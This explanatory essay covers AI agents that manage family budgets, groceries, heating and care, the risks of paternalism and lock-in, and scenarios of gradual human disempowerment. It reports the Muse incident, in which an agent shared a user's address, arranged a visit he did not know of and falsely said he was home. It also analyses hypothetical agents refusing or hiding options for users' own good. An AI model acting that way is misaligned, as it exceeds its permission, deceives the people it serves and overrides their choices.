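# AI systems that allocate household and community resources on people's behalf: the risks of paternalism and lock-in

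## What it means to let an AI system allocate for you

To allocate is to divide something limited among people or uses, such as a month's pay among rent, food and savings, or a care worker's mornings among the people who need help getting dressed. Families do this all day, mostly without noticing, and they have long delegated parts of it to other people and to machines. Automated thermostats control when a house uses energy, and some public agencies use algorithms to set a person's hours of home care. In 2026 the large technology companies began to offer families a more general tool, the *AI agent*, which is an AI model that carries out tasks itself through connected accounts, websites or devices. Current agents can fill a grocery basket, keep a shared calendar and pay at the checkout.

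An *allocating system* is software that decides, rather than just advises, how to divide money, time, energy, goods or care. Its *principal* is the person or group on whose behalf it acts. Such a system can fail in familiar ways, such as buying the wrong thing or leaking a password, but two other risks remain even when it works as intended. It may override or steer people for their own good (paternalism), and it may become so hard to leave that people stay with it when they would prefer something else (lock-in). Improving the software removes neither risk, and it may make lock-in more likely because people build more of their lives around a system that works.

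### From advice to action

People hand a decision over by degrees. Five steps cover most of the ground:

1. The system informs. Google lets people connect Gemini, its AI assistant, to their bank accounts. Gemini can then point out that a subscription has gone up in price, but it cannot move any money, as Engadget's *Google now lets people connect Gemini to their bank accounts* (2026) explains.
2. The system recommends. A parent asks for a week of dinners under $150, the assistant writes a meal plan and a shopping list, and the parent decides whether to buy any of it.
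3. The system acts after approval. An agent finds a coffee maker, and the shopper looks over the item and the total before confirming with a fingerprint. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment tool that works this way.
4. The system acts unless someone stops it. A standing grocery order goes to the shop every Thursday at six, and anyone who wants something different has to change the basket before then.
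5. The system acts and the people affected cannot stop it. A landlord's controller turns down the heating in a whole building at eleven at night, and the flats have no dial.

Informing and recommending are not strictly allocation, although a recommendation that nobody ever turns down has much the same effect. The biggest change on the list is from a system that acts only with approval to one that acts unless someone objects, because silence then allows the action instead of blocking it. Suppose a parent is ill for a week and answers no messages. An agent that needs approval to buy groceries will leave the fridge empty by Friday, while one that acts without it will fill the fridge with whatever it picks. Which is worse depends on the household, but for a frail person living alone it is surely the empty fridge.

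Advance permission falls between the two. A person who sets a $100 limit for a coffee maker has given some permission, but has not agreed to any particular coffee maker and may not have agreed to buy one at all. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* recommends explicitly telling the agent that a budget is a ceiling and does not authorize a purchase.

A similar gap appeared in September 2026, when Matt Robb had Muse, Meta's AI agent, handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. As Sood reported in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (2026), Muse agreed a price with a buyer, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising that anyone was coming. The buyer came at about 9:15 pm. According to Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace*, Muse then sent an automated message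 saying that Robb was there, when he was not. Mint attributes the problem to the difference between permitting a task and approving each action within it. The evidence is Robb's own account and screenshots, and Meta was still investigating when Sood wrote, so it is unclear whether Muse exceeded its permissions. If it did not, the case is more worrying, because general permission to sell a keyboard would then have covered inviting a stranger to Robb's home.

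### What is on offer in late 2026

Google's CC is the agent aimed most directly at families. It began in December 2025 as an assistant that emailed one person a morning summary, as Google's *Help boost your daily productivity with CC, a new experimental AI agent* (2025) describes. Google Labs extended it to households on 17 September 2026, as Shane announced in *The new CC, an AI agent built for families* (2026). Up to six family members can share emails and files with CC, which keeps one calendar and task list for all of them and sends everyone a daily briefing, according to Engadget's *Google's revamped CC is an AI agent for families and groups*. It cannot search a member's own inbox or add or remove members. Its shared memory separates household facts, such as a regular grocery list, from details about individuals, as Digital Trends' *Google’s new AI agent wants to take the stress out*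 reports. It also plans weekly meals. CC is still an experiment. Only adults in the United States can use it, and newcomers join a waiting list, according to Lilly's *Google Gives Families Their Own AI Agent To Manage Daily Chaos* (2026).

Gemini's task mode, which Newsroom America listed on 17 November 2026, reaches far more people. In *Put Gemini to work for you*, Google offers it free to hundreds of millions of people in six countries and gives examples from the author's home. Gemini traced a surprise electricity bill of $389 mainly to a heat pump that switched on at about four in the afternoon, at peak prices. It also put school dates on the calendar, found a clash, and suggested asking another parent to swap carpool duty. Companies choose which successes to publicise, and Google concedes in the same post that some tasks will fail or fall short.

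Meta launched Muse in September 2026, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent*. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) sets out its approval rules. Muse serves individuals, but some families already share one. In Tom's Guide's *I used Meta Muse as an AI house manager for my family*, a mother of three describes how Muse turned her plain account of a normal week into a calendar, chore list, grocery list and seven-day meal plan. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, the same month (Bonifacic, *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, 2026). They reached subscribers on the $20-a-month plan on 2 December, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). Gulf News' *From finding deals to tracking bills* repeats OpenAI's example of a Dot that looks into why a household bill has gone up and searches for something cheaper. Dots also read connected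 accounts without being asked. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* quotes OpenAI's rule that the tools for this background research cannot directly send messages, change content or control a browser.

The four products draw the line between asking and acting in different places:

| Product | Steps that wait for a person's yes | Steps that can go ahead without a fresh yes |
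|---|---|---|
| CC | Filling in forms and writing shopping lists, as Engadget reports; any action outside the family group, as Digital Trends reports | Preparing the shared morning briefing |
| Gemini task mode | Clicking "Buy", though Google also accepts approval in advance | Routine steps that the user has set to "Always allow", such as adding cereal to a grocery cart |
| Muse | Every purchase, each time, under the rules that Meta sets out; sending an email, unless the user has relaxed that rule | Tasks that Meta rates "low-risk", as Engadget reports, and other steps, purchases excepted, that the user has allowed for a chosen period |
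| Dots | Every purchase through ChatGPT Wallet, with a security check that OpenAI requires | Background reading and private notes; whatever the user's own rules permit |

The companies restrict their agents most when it comes to buying, but even those restrictions are loosening. Google combines advance approval with a hard spending cap. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports that OpenAI expects users will eventually approve purchases by spending limit, category or period, which would leave each individual purchase to the agent. In a 2 December post quoted by PYMNTS, OpenAI described Dots as "less likely to ask for permission you've already given", though they still check before important actions. Every approval request takes some of the user's attention, and these companies compete on convenience, so they are probably under pressure to ask less often.

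Approval at the checkout also comes late. By the time a parent accepts a basket of forty items, the agent has chosen the brands, the quantities and whose favourite cereal to include. The approval also comes from only one person. CC asks for "a user's permission", in Engadget's words, and it is debatable whether one household member's approval should be enough for the other five.

### Who the system acts for

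People's ability to consent to an AI system that allocates for them, or to stop using it, depends heavily on whom the system acts for. In a single household, the adult who installed the agent can cancel it at any time, but the rest of the family is in a weaker position. CC is open only to adults, and OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* states that Dots are too, so a fifteen-year-old has to follow the family schedule but has no account through which to object to it. He can complain to his parents but can't easily leave.

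In a voluntary community that shares a resource, the AI system's principal is the group. For example, thirty homes might share a solar battery and use software to decide whose car charges first. Members consented when they joined and can vote on the rules, but those who lose a vote must live by a rule they opposed. A member who leaves gives up a share of the battery and may have to move house.

When a county uses an algorithm to set hours of home care, the county is the principal. The person who receives the care did not choose the system and may not know it exists. They consent only through elections, if at all. They can appeal a decision but can't reverse it themselves, and leaving the system means paying for care privately or going without. An error that would annoy a family using a shopping agent can therefore do much more harm here, even if both systems are equally accurate.

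These distinctions are less clear in real cases. A grandmother whose son manages the heating, food and care visits through an agent on his phone is formally part of a household that chose its system, but in practice her position may be closer to that of the county's clients.

### An invented household and the terms it illustrates

In this invented example, Carmen and Joel both work full time. They live with their son Theo, who is fifteen, and Joel's mother Agnes, who is 82 and has a care worker for two hours every weekday morning. Their AI agent controls a monthly budget of $2,000: $1,100 for groceries, $300 for heating and electricity, $400 for the family's share of Agnes's care, and $200 for everything else. It may move money among these four categories. It sends the grocery order on Thursdays at six unless someone changes the basket, keeps the house at 20 °C by day and 17 °C by night,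 and manages the calendar, including the care worker's visits. Carmen set it up, and she and Joel have it on their phones. Theo has no account, and Agnes rarely opens hers. The agent has more freedom than today's products allow. It buys groceries without asking each time, which neither Muse nor ChatGPT Wallet permits.

A *default* is what happens if a person does nothing. If no one changes Thursday's basket, it arrives as the agent composed it. To *override* the agent is to reverse one of its decisions while continuing to use it, as when Joel puts the good coffee back on the list. *Exit* means leaving the system altogether, either for another one or to do the task oneself, as when Carmen cancels the agent and goes back to a list on the fridge. Easy overrides do not guarantee an easy exit. Joel can change the coffee in five seconds and still face a month of trouble getting rid of the agent.

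*Paternalism* means interfering with or steering a person's choice, without their consent, for that person's own good. Suppose Agnes likes salted herring, but the agent leaves it out of the basket because her medical notes mention high blood pressure, and she never agreed to that. If she had asked for help cutting down on salt, the same omission would be a service to her. If the agent dropped the herring because the grocery money was running low, that might be unfair to Agnes, but it would be a budget decision, not paternalism. The agent could also steer her more gently by keeping the herring available but listing it last, below six kinds of unsalted fish.

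*Dependence* means that a person or group can no longer do acceptably well without the system. After two years, neither Carmen nor Joel could say which morning the care worker comes late, or what the pharmacy delivers and when. A week without the agent would therefore mean missed visits and missed pills.

A *switching cost* is the money, time and information a user loses by changing systems. Suppose a rival agent would save the family $15 a month but take twelve hours to set up. If Carmen values her time at $25 an hour, switching would cost $300, which the savings would take twenty months to cover. That figure excludes the loss of two years of notes on what Agnes will eat. Existing products differ in how much control they give users over stored memories. Meta lets users read, edit or wipe what Muse remembers. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that Dot users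 cannot delete single memories and must delete the whole agent to clear what it has retained. According to Search Engine Journal, disconnecting an app does not erase what the Dot has already saved from it, and a reset removes scheduled tasks along with the memories. Clearing the memory would therefore be a large step for a family that organizes its week around those tasks.

*Path dependence* means that earlier choices or accidents narrow the range of likely later outcomes. Carmen picked this agent because it came free with her phone. It worked best with one grocery chain, so the family shopped there, and when the thermostat broke they bought a model that the agent could control. Nobody chose the whole arrangement, but by the third year few other agents would work with it.

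*Lock-in* is a state that persists because leaving it is impossible, or very difficult or expensive, even if people would now prefer another. The family is locked in if all four of them would rather have a different agent but keep the old one because switching is too hard. Lock-in and dependence often occur together, but either can occur alone. A household that cannot manage without an agent, but can change providers in an afternoon, is dependent on having an agent but not locked in to any one of them. A household that could easily do its own shopping, but signed a three-year contract with a heavy penalty for leaving, is locked in without being dependent.

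### How paternalism and lock-in feed each other

Whether an agent is being paternalistic depends on what it decides and why. Paternalism can happen on the agent's first day, and Agnes can undo it in a minute if she notices. Lock-in builds up over time and doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so even an obedient agent that never steered anybody could produce it. Asking Agnes what she agreed to and giving her an override she can actually use addresses the paternalism in the herring decision. It does not make the agent easier to leave, which depends on whether the family can take its records elsewhere and whether anyone still knows how to manage the week without it.

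Paternalism and lock-in can make each other worse. Suppose an agent leaves herring out of Agnes's groceries and she tires of asking for it. After a year, her purchase history contains no herring, and an agent that relies on this history will mistake the effect of its own interference for her taste. If it also takes over her appointments to spare her the worry, she loses practice at managing them, and her family has one more reason to keep the agent.

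Lock-in can also lead to paternalism. When customers can leave easily, a provider that adds unwanted health rules to its grocery service loses them. Once leaving means paying $300 and losing two years of notes, most families will complain but stay, and the provider can impose stricter rules next time. The county's clients are in that position from the start because they never had an easy way to leave.

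People sometimes want arrangements that are hard to leave. Carmen might ask the agent to refuse any increase in the $200 pot until the month is over, because she knows she will be tempted to raise it in the last week. The refusal is not paternalism, because she consented to it. It is not lock-in either if, on the 28th, she is annoyed but would set the same rule again. The case is harder if she has really changed her mind and the agent still holds her to the old instruction.

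## Written scenarios of households and communities run by AI

Families have had agents like CC and Muse for only a few months, so nobody can yet observe how twenty years with one changes a household or neighborhood, and written scenarios have to substitute for that evidence. A useful scenario spells out each causal step so that readers can judge whether it would really happen. The main scenarios end differently, but each has to explain why a system would keep serving people who can't easily correct it or leave it.

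### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a future in which no AI ever seizes power and people lose control of their societies all the same. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, they argue, for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting. Institutions also depend on people: a firm needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than the deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it missing. Their argument needs roughly these steps:

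1. AI systems become cheaper or better than people at most work, including the work of making decisions.
2. Organisations that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't, so most of them hand over.
3. Ordinary people earn less and pay less tax, and institutions lose a practical reason to look after them.
4. Voting, striking and shopping lose force, because people have less to withhold.
5. The losses spread. Companies that profit from the change use their money to shape law and opinion, and a state that steps in to support people gains power over them.
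6. People can no longer win their influence back.

The sixth step does not follow from the other five. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction for lock-in at the scale of a civilisation, counting disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, so human wants and human work still drive most of the economy. Few shoppers intend to influence production, but when they buy coffee, somebody grows more of it. When an agent picks the coffee, the shop learns what the agent picks. If one agent leaves Agnes's herring out of the basket, the shop won't notice. If the same AI model fills a hundred thousand baskets and leaves out salted fish for everyone with high blood pressure, the shop may stop stocking herring. Agnes then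 can't buy it there, even if she overrides her agent or walks to the shop herself.

Customs and beliefs have always depended on people to keep them going. This has limited the harm they could do, since a custom that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that limit to weaken once AI systems also create and pass on culture. They also expect people who don't use these systems to lose social contact. For example, neighbours' AI agents could arrange a street party by comparing calendars, so that the one man without an agent never hears about it.

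On the state, Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxpayers and so have less need to listen to them. They also stress that human officials can question an order or bend a rule. A care assessor who visits Agnes and sees the stairs may find her an extra hour a week. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) briefly describes how such discretion disappears. In that account, officials delegate more as human deliberation starts to look slow. They then lose the skill through disuse, so they can't contest what the system does.

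People can lose influence without going hungry. Kulveit and colleagues call it *relative* disempowerment when people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, and *absolute* disempowerment when they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. In a relatively disempowered household, people have plenty of food and a warm home but make few decisions of any importance.

### Objections and replies

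*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique, accepts that AI could push most people out of economic and political life but doubts that it would push out everyone. It argues that people would still own the capital, which AI systems could invest for them, and that governments could tax AI earnings at more than 50%. Kulveit replied in the comments that property and taxation both depend on the state to enforce them, so this remedy relies more heavily on the state just as it is losing its reasons to care about people. Another commenter, answering on Kulveit's behalf, said that a worker who loses her savings can still earn, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

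The critic expects human customers to keep culture in check, because people whom AI content exploits will visibly do badly and others will copy those who are thriving. Kulveit answers that culture shapes what customers want, so their wants cannot serve as an independent check on it. This seems right, and a year without herring might change Agnes's appetite for it as well as her purchase history. But it does not settle whether culture's influence on customers would outweigh their influence on culture.

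The two sides disagree about whether leaders who formally hold power would keep real control of the state. The critic cannot see how presidents and chief executives with honest AI advisers would lose control. Kulveit points to the British king, because officials do a great deal in his name that he does not decide. His co-author David Duvenaud makes the same comparison in an interview with Wiblin and adds the English aristocrats, who owned the land but missed most of the new industrial wealth. A commenter on the critique objects that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was beheaded, and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered it. The objection weakens the analogy as a model of slow, bloodless decline, but the king's position does show that someone can keep a title after losing the power that once came with it.

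Much of the dispute is about what "alignment" means. Roughly, an aligned AI system does what people want. The critic thinks that convincing versions of the scenario either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding all the power. The critic guesses that, if alignment is solved, the disempowerment of all humans is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Kulveit replies that the scenario can still happen when an AI system does what its developer wants and approves, and doesn't settle conflicts in any outrageous way, because the systems inside an institution will serve the institution.

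The critic makes two other points that matter for families. The first is that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI might be very good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. The second is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. One of the paper's authors replied that people under pressure accept bad long-term bargains, and that each person who accepts one makes it harder for others to refuse.

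### Does the argument reach the kitchen?

The second step mostly fails inside a family, because households don't compete as businesses do. A bakery that insists on human approval for every order may lose out to one that doesn't and close. If Carmen spends an hour on Sunday planning meals, she loses an hour, but no rival family takes over her house. Pressure can still come from outside if the care agency starts to accept bookings only from agents, or the supermarket keeps its best prices for them. Managing without an agent then becomes harder or more expensive. But agencies and shops choose these policies, and a regulator could forbid them.

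The third step is weaker still. Agnes's family feeds her out of affection, duty and legal obligation, not because it needs her labour, and it would still have those reasons if an agent ran the entire house. A smaller part of the argument does apply. Suppose Theo cooks on Tuesdays. Because the others rely on him, he largely decides what they eat that night, and they pay attention if he threatens to stop cooking. If the agent begins ordering Tuesday's dinner, Theo saves an hour but loses that say in the house, even though nobody intended it.

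Recovery is also easier at home. Carmen can cancel the agent, and if she has forgotten how to manage the week, she can ask a neighbour. But as more of the street delegates, she is less likely to find a neighbour who still knows how. This is probably the clearest case of a choice that is harmless when one household makes it but risky when thirty do.

The critic's alternative ending, in which a few people end up with the power, fits a household better than the original does, because Carmen set up the agent and can change its instructions. It might be reassuring for humanity as a whole that somebody stays in charge, but it wouldn't reassure Agnes or Theo if Carmen were always that person.

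The argument applies best to county care, though in a narrower form. People who need help getting dressed never had much power through their work or taxes. They have relied on votes, courts and the discretion of officials, and automation directly removes that discretion.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests how individual habits could add up to the larger problem. It argues that before people compete with independent AI systems, they will compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams win while expressing values that people working alone would not have chosen, much of the economy could drift toward those values. The paper also says that deferring to an AI is not a problem in itself, which is surely right for small choices such as which laundry detergent to buy.

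### Giving everyone a representative

Kulveit and colleagues' possible remedies include AI delegates that argue faithfully for people's interests. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, describes a whole society organized around such delegates. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people can settle most conflicts privately if bargaining is easy. It seldom is, because people have to find the other party, agree on terms and enforce them. Economists call this effort a *transaction cost*, and Krier thinks AI agents could cut it to almost nothing.

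In an invented dispute, a neighbour would pay up to $30 to play the drums on Sunday afternoon, and Carmen's family values the quiet at $20. If the family has a right to quiet, the neighbour can buy the afternoon for $25, leaving each side $5 better off. If the neighbour has a right to make noise, the family will not pay the $30 it would take to stop him. He plays either way, but the family gets $25 only in the first case. Today there would probably be no deal, because a shared gain of $10 isn't worth an awkward half-hour on the doorstep, but two AI agents could settle it in a second.

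Krier expects agents to start with small matters, such as an office thermostat, the shared resources of an apartment block or the division of chores, and move on to planning disputes as people come to trust them. He describes a delivery truck whose agent either pays a "clean air fee" to enter a street where a child has asthma or chooses another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agents drop the price. For questions such as the character of a neighbourhood, he would give each person an equal vote instead of letting money determine the outcome.

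He admits that bargaining cannot settle who starts with which rights, and leaves that to existing law and democratic politics. He also admits that wealth distorts the prices. A family short of money might accept $8 to put up with noise because it needs the money.

Krier's answer to people who hold out for absurd sums is weaker. Homeowners facing a developer would each privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software would turn the figures into one offer. Krier argues that nobody gains by exaggerating, since everyone receives the same price and an inflated figure may prevent the deal. This is true only if an owner's figure cannot change the price. Suppose all thirty owners must agree and the common price is the highest minimum. If twenty-nine would take $10,000 and one would take $15,000, the last owner sets the price. By claiming $20,000, he earns $5,000 more, provided the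 developer can afford it. Krier's second safeguard, a tax on the value each person claims, would discourage this, but somebody would have to administer it.

People will also have unequal agents. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, cite early studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. In their own example, two holidaymakers' agents try to book the same room. One agent gives up the room in return for virtual currency, which it later spends on something its user cares about more. To keep such a market fair, they propose giving every user the same amount of currency at the start, an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The result passes his *envy test* if nobody prefers another person's goods and leftover money to their own.

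A market can fail the test even when everyone starts with equal money. Suppose two of the thirty homes that share a battery each begin the week with 100 credits, and both want an evening charging slot. One agent gets a slot for 40 credits, and a clumsier agent pays 70 for an equally good one. The second household would rather have the first household's slot and remaining 60 credits than its own slot and 30. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that better agents may bid better, and that people without agents would need some other protection. Equal credits also don't account for unequal needs, since a home with an oxygen machine must bid for power that its neighbours can do without. And if the credits go to households rather than individuals, Carmen will be spending Agnes's share.

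Krier proposes that governments or charities pay for basic agents, with generous credits for health care, education and democratic decisions but not for disputes over garage parking. The credits would therefore not cover poorer families for many of the everyday disputes that he expects agents to settle first. He also suggests a basic allowance of computing power that people could use as they liked, partly because he thinks it paternalistic for a central body to decide which services are essential.

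His diet example bears on paternalism. A health insurer's agent studies what a customer eats and offers her a lower premium if her own agent discourages sugary purchases. Agnes could consent to a similar deal for salt, but if Joel pays the premium and accepts on her behalf, she has not consented.

The hopeful scenario depends most on customers being able to leave. Krier expects them to identify and abandon disloyal agents quickly in a market "with switching costs approaching zero". But Carmen would lose $300 and two years of notes by switching. Customers also want more than loyalty. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on markets with AI agents, describes users as weighing the quality of decisions against the effort saved, so a mediocre agent that never bothers anyone could sell very well.

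Readers raised other doubts in comments on the website of the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay. One pointed out that some friction is useful because taking trouble over a complaint shows that a person means it. Another observed that people could already put prices on many nuisances but hate doing so. The second doubt may be more serious for neighbours. A man who turns his music down as a favour might resent an invoice for it, and the neighbours would lose something that the price does not measure. Even so, the idea has institutional support. Obadia (2026) sets out a programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency, in which agents would act as people's "faithful representatives".

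### When the other side's agents agree with one another

A personal agent may help less against a public agency than against a drummer. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes an imagined welfare system in which citizens' agents apply for benefits and the agencies' agents check claims, pay them and look for fraud. Darius and colleagues know of no welfare system that works this way yet, and they do not claim that one will. They extrapolate from simpler software, chiefly SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud.

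In Agnes's case, Joel's agent would apply for more care hours, and the county's agent would score the application for risk. The law forbids it to use ethnicity, but postcode and household size can stand in for ethnicity without anyone intending it. The county's agent would label Agnes "high-risk". The housing and tax agencies would receive the label without the data behind it, and their agents would treat it as a fact about her. Because all the agencies rely on similar data and scoring methods, their agents would tend to agree, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

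That agreement is weak evidence, as a hypothetical example shows. If three agencies each wrongly flagged one honest applicant in ten, and did so independently, all three would wrongly flag only one honest applicant in a thousand. If the second and third agencies copied the first, all three would wrongly flag one in ten. An official would naturally trust three matching labels more than one, but the copied labels add no evidence.

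The system then allocates resources according to these labels. Investigators check labeled people more closely and find more irregularities, partly because they are checking more closely. Families tire of the extra checks and stop applying. The system treats the drop in applications as a drop in need, and budgets fall. Eventually people leave the system altogether, or their agents withdraw them. After the first mistake, the harm grows even if every agent does what its designers intended.

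Having a representative could even backfire. Darius and colleagues suggest that an agency's agent may treat a very polished application as suspicious. Wealthier people can keep their agents' data private, while people who depend on subsidies have to share theirs. The early steps of this scenario are much more believable than the late ones, because Darius and colleagues can cite SyRI as a precedent for the stand-in variables and for labels that passed between agencies. They have far less evidence for the final stage, in which democracy erodes.

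### One good ruler instead of many bargains

In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark sketches twelve futures with very advanced AI. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises one, the "benevolent dictator", as a society in which everybody knows that the AI is in charge and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is good. Math Scholar's *The future of artificial intelligence* says that people tolerate this AI because it does the job rather well. In another scenario, a "gatekeeper" AI interferes as little as possible, except to prevent anyone from building a rival. Tegmark's "libertarian utopia", in which people and machines coexist peacefully under property rights, is closer to Krier's world.

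The benevolent dictator scenario requires fewer steps than Krier's bargaining society because it doesn't depend on working markets or negotiation between neighbours. Someone must build an AI that understands what is good for people, and the AI must gain control and stay good. If it doesn't stay good, nobody can do anything about it. Popular approval is a weak safeguard, because most people can approve without everyone consenting, and people who cannot leave have reasons to accept the arrangement. Alexis de Tocqueville warned of a mild, all-providing power of this kind long before computers existed.

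Krier's main argument against a central planner, which follows the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that no central office can know what each household knows about its own circumstances. One of his readers replied that this might be true of human planners but not of an AI with local sensors and feedback everywhere. If so, the argument from knowledge weakens as AI improves, and the case against a planner rests on liberty, the principle that people should decide some things for themselves even if a ruler would decide them better. That principle also counts against Krier's own agents. Cosmos Institute's *The Division of Judgment* warns that agents that bargain for people could also organise those people's lives more thoroughly than any Soviet planner imagined, or shape their choices until they are less able to set their own purposes.

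The family agent of 2026 looks more like a benevolent ruler than a bargaining representative, because one system serves Carmen, Joel, Agnes and Theo together and no agent represents Theo alone. Giving each of them a separate agent would bring the household closer to Krier's picture, but the four agents would then have to negotiate shared decisions such as the thermostat setting.

### How much weight a story can bear

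A scenario can show that an outcome is possible, and how it could happen. The welfare story and the herring both show that harm can occur without a malfunction or a villain. But a scenario doesn't show how likely its outcome is. Suppose that a scenario needs six steps, and that each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The whole story then has about a 26% chance of happening. At 95% a step, the chance is about 74%, and at 60% it is less than 5%. A reader could find any of those figures reasonable for a step such as "most organisations hand over", and nobody has measured the actual probability. The hopeful stories have the same weakness. Krier's, for example, needs loyal agents, easy switching and honest enforcement all at once.

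Formal models, such as RAND's model of lost collective control, make the assumptions explicit but still need data. Kulveit and colleagues propose collecting some, including how much money AI systems spend without supervision. A family could start by counting how many of its Thursday grocery orders go out before anyone has looked at them.

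## Arguments about when help becomes paternalism

If an AI planner could learn as much about a household as its members know, the case against letting it decide would have to rest on liberty. John Stuart Mill made that case in *On Liberty* (1859). Two of his arguments matter most here, and they differ greatly in how well they hold once software plans well.

One argument, from Mill, is that even the most ordinary person can know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. An outsider has to reason from general rules, which may be false, or true in general but wrong for this person. An agent that removes herring from Agnes's basket because of her blood pressure is applying such a rule. The rule may be good, but the agent doesn't know that she eats half a fillet on Fridays and has otherwise lost interest in food.

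Mill's other argument is that judgement and self-control, like muscles, improve only with use. Someone who chooses his own way of life has to observe, foresee, decide and hold to the decision, while someone who lets others choose it needs only the ability to imitate. Mill accepts that the imitator might end up on a good path and avoid harm, but thinks it also matters what sort of person he is. He imagines machines in human form that could build houses, try court cases and say prayers, and thinks replacing real people with them would be a considerable loss.

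Mill was attacking conformity to custom, but a recommended basket, like a custom, is a ready-made answer. He didn't object to using such answers. He says other people's experience is evidence and deserves some deference, as long as each person works out which parts of it suit her own case. By that standard, Carmen exercises her judgement when she reads the agent's meal plan and changes Wednesday's meal, but not when she taps "accept" on the way to the car without reading it.

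The knowledge argument depends on who knows more, so a well-informed agent could defeat it. The practice argument would still hold, and might even be stronger, because people have less reason to practise when the machine is usually right. In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin (not the Ronald Dworkin of the envy test) finds a further idea in Mill, that free choice has absolute value whatever it leads to. He points out that arguments from good results can only create a presumption against interference, not an absolute ban.

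Mill's argument covers only adults of sound mind, and only conduct that mainly concerns themselves. Theo is fifteen, and Mill puts the burden of proof for children on those who oppose interference. Few household purchases concern only one person. If Joel spends the family's $200 pot on a coffee grinder, nothing is left for Theo's shoes. Mill discusses a man whose extravagance leaves him unable to support his family, and blames him for failing in that duty rather than for the extravagance. An agent that blocks the grinder to keep money for the shoes is protecting Theo, rather than protecting Joel from himself.

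### Dworkin's three conditions

Dworkin gives the standard analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing, or omitting, Z when three conditions hold:

1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
2. X does it without Y's consent.
3. X does it only because X believes that it will make Y better off or otherwise serve Y's interests, values or good.

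An action can lack a person's consent without being against their will. If Agnes has never noticed that the herring is missing, she has neither objected nor consented to its omission.

The third condition is hard to apply to software, which may not have beliefs or motives in the ordinary sense. In practice, one can instead ask who set the rule and why. If Carmen typed "keep Agnes's salt down", Carmen is acting paternalistically through the agent. If the developer built in a health rule for everyone over seventy, the developer is the paternalist. If a supermarket paid to put its own unsalted cod at the top of the list, nobody is being paternalistic, and Agnes should complain about a conflict of interest instead. All three rules could produce the same basket, so one cannot tell from the basket alone whether anyone has acted paternalistically.

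Philosophers disagree about when paternalism is justified. Mill's example is a man about to walk onto an unsafe bridge. A *soft* paternalist would stop him just long enough to find out whether he knows of the danger, then let him go if he knows and still wants to cross. A *hard* paternalist would sometimes stop him even then.

A related distinction is between means and ends. Suppose Agnes wants above all to live long enough to see Theo finish school, and doesn't realise how salty herring is. A *weak* paternalist may correct her choice of means. If she knows how salty it is and prefers a good Friday supper to a slightly longer life, only a *strong* paternalist would intervene, because he would have to claim that she wants the wrong thing.

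### Refusing, delaying, hiding and reordering

Refusal is the clearest case. Suppose Agnes asks for herring and the agent won't order it because of the salt. How far this limits her liberty depends on her alternatives. The limit is minor if she can walk to the shop, but if the agent is her only way to buy food, it restricts what she can eat. If she already knows about the salt, refusing for her own good is hard paternalism.

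A delay can be a proper form of soft paternalism. The agent holds Agnes's herring order until she has seen a note about salt, then places it if she confirms. Mill approved of something similar for poisons. He thought the law could require a warning label, because no buyer can wish not to know what the bottle contains, but that requiring a doctor's certificate every time would put the poison out of reach for some honest buyers. A delay also has to be short relative to the deadline. The family's order goes out at six on Thursdays, so a ten-minute pause that starts at 5:55 would leave Agnes without herring that week.

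Hiding an option is usually worse than refusing it, though gentler, because people can't override or complain about an interference they don't know about. If the agent leaves herring out of the search results, Agnes may conclude that the shop has stopped selling it and not think to override the agent or complain to Carmen. Dworkin counts lying, and withholding information that a person has a right to, among the clear cases of interference.

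Reordering is harder to classify. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein would call a list that puts herring below the unsalted fish a *nudge*, a way of presenting choices that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding anything or significantly changing anyone's economic incentives. Dworkin doubts that nudges meet his first condition and thinks "benevolence" would describe them about as well as "paternalism". In the wider sense of paternalism, which includes steering, the list is paternalistic if somebody arranged it for Agnes's good without asking her. But some fish has to come first, so even an alphabetical list would influence her choice, though nobody intended it to.

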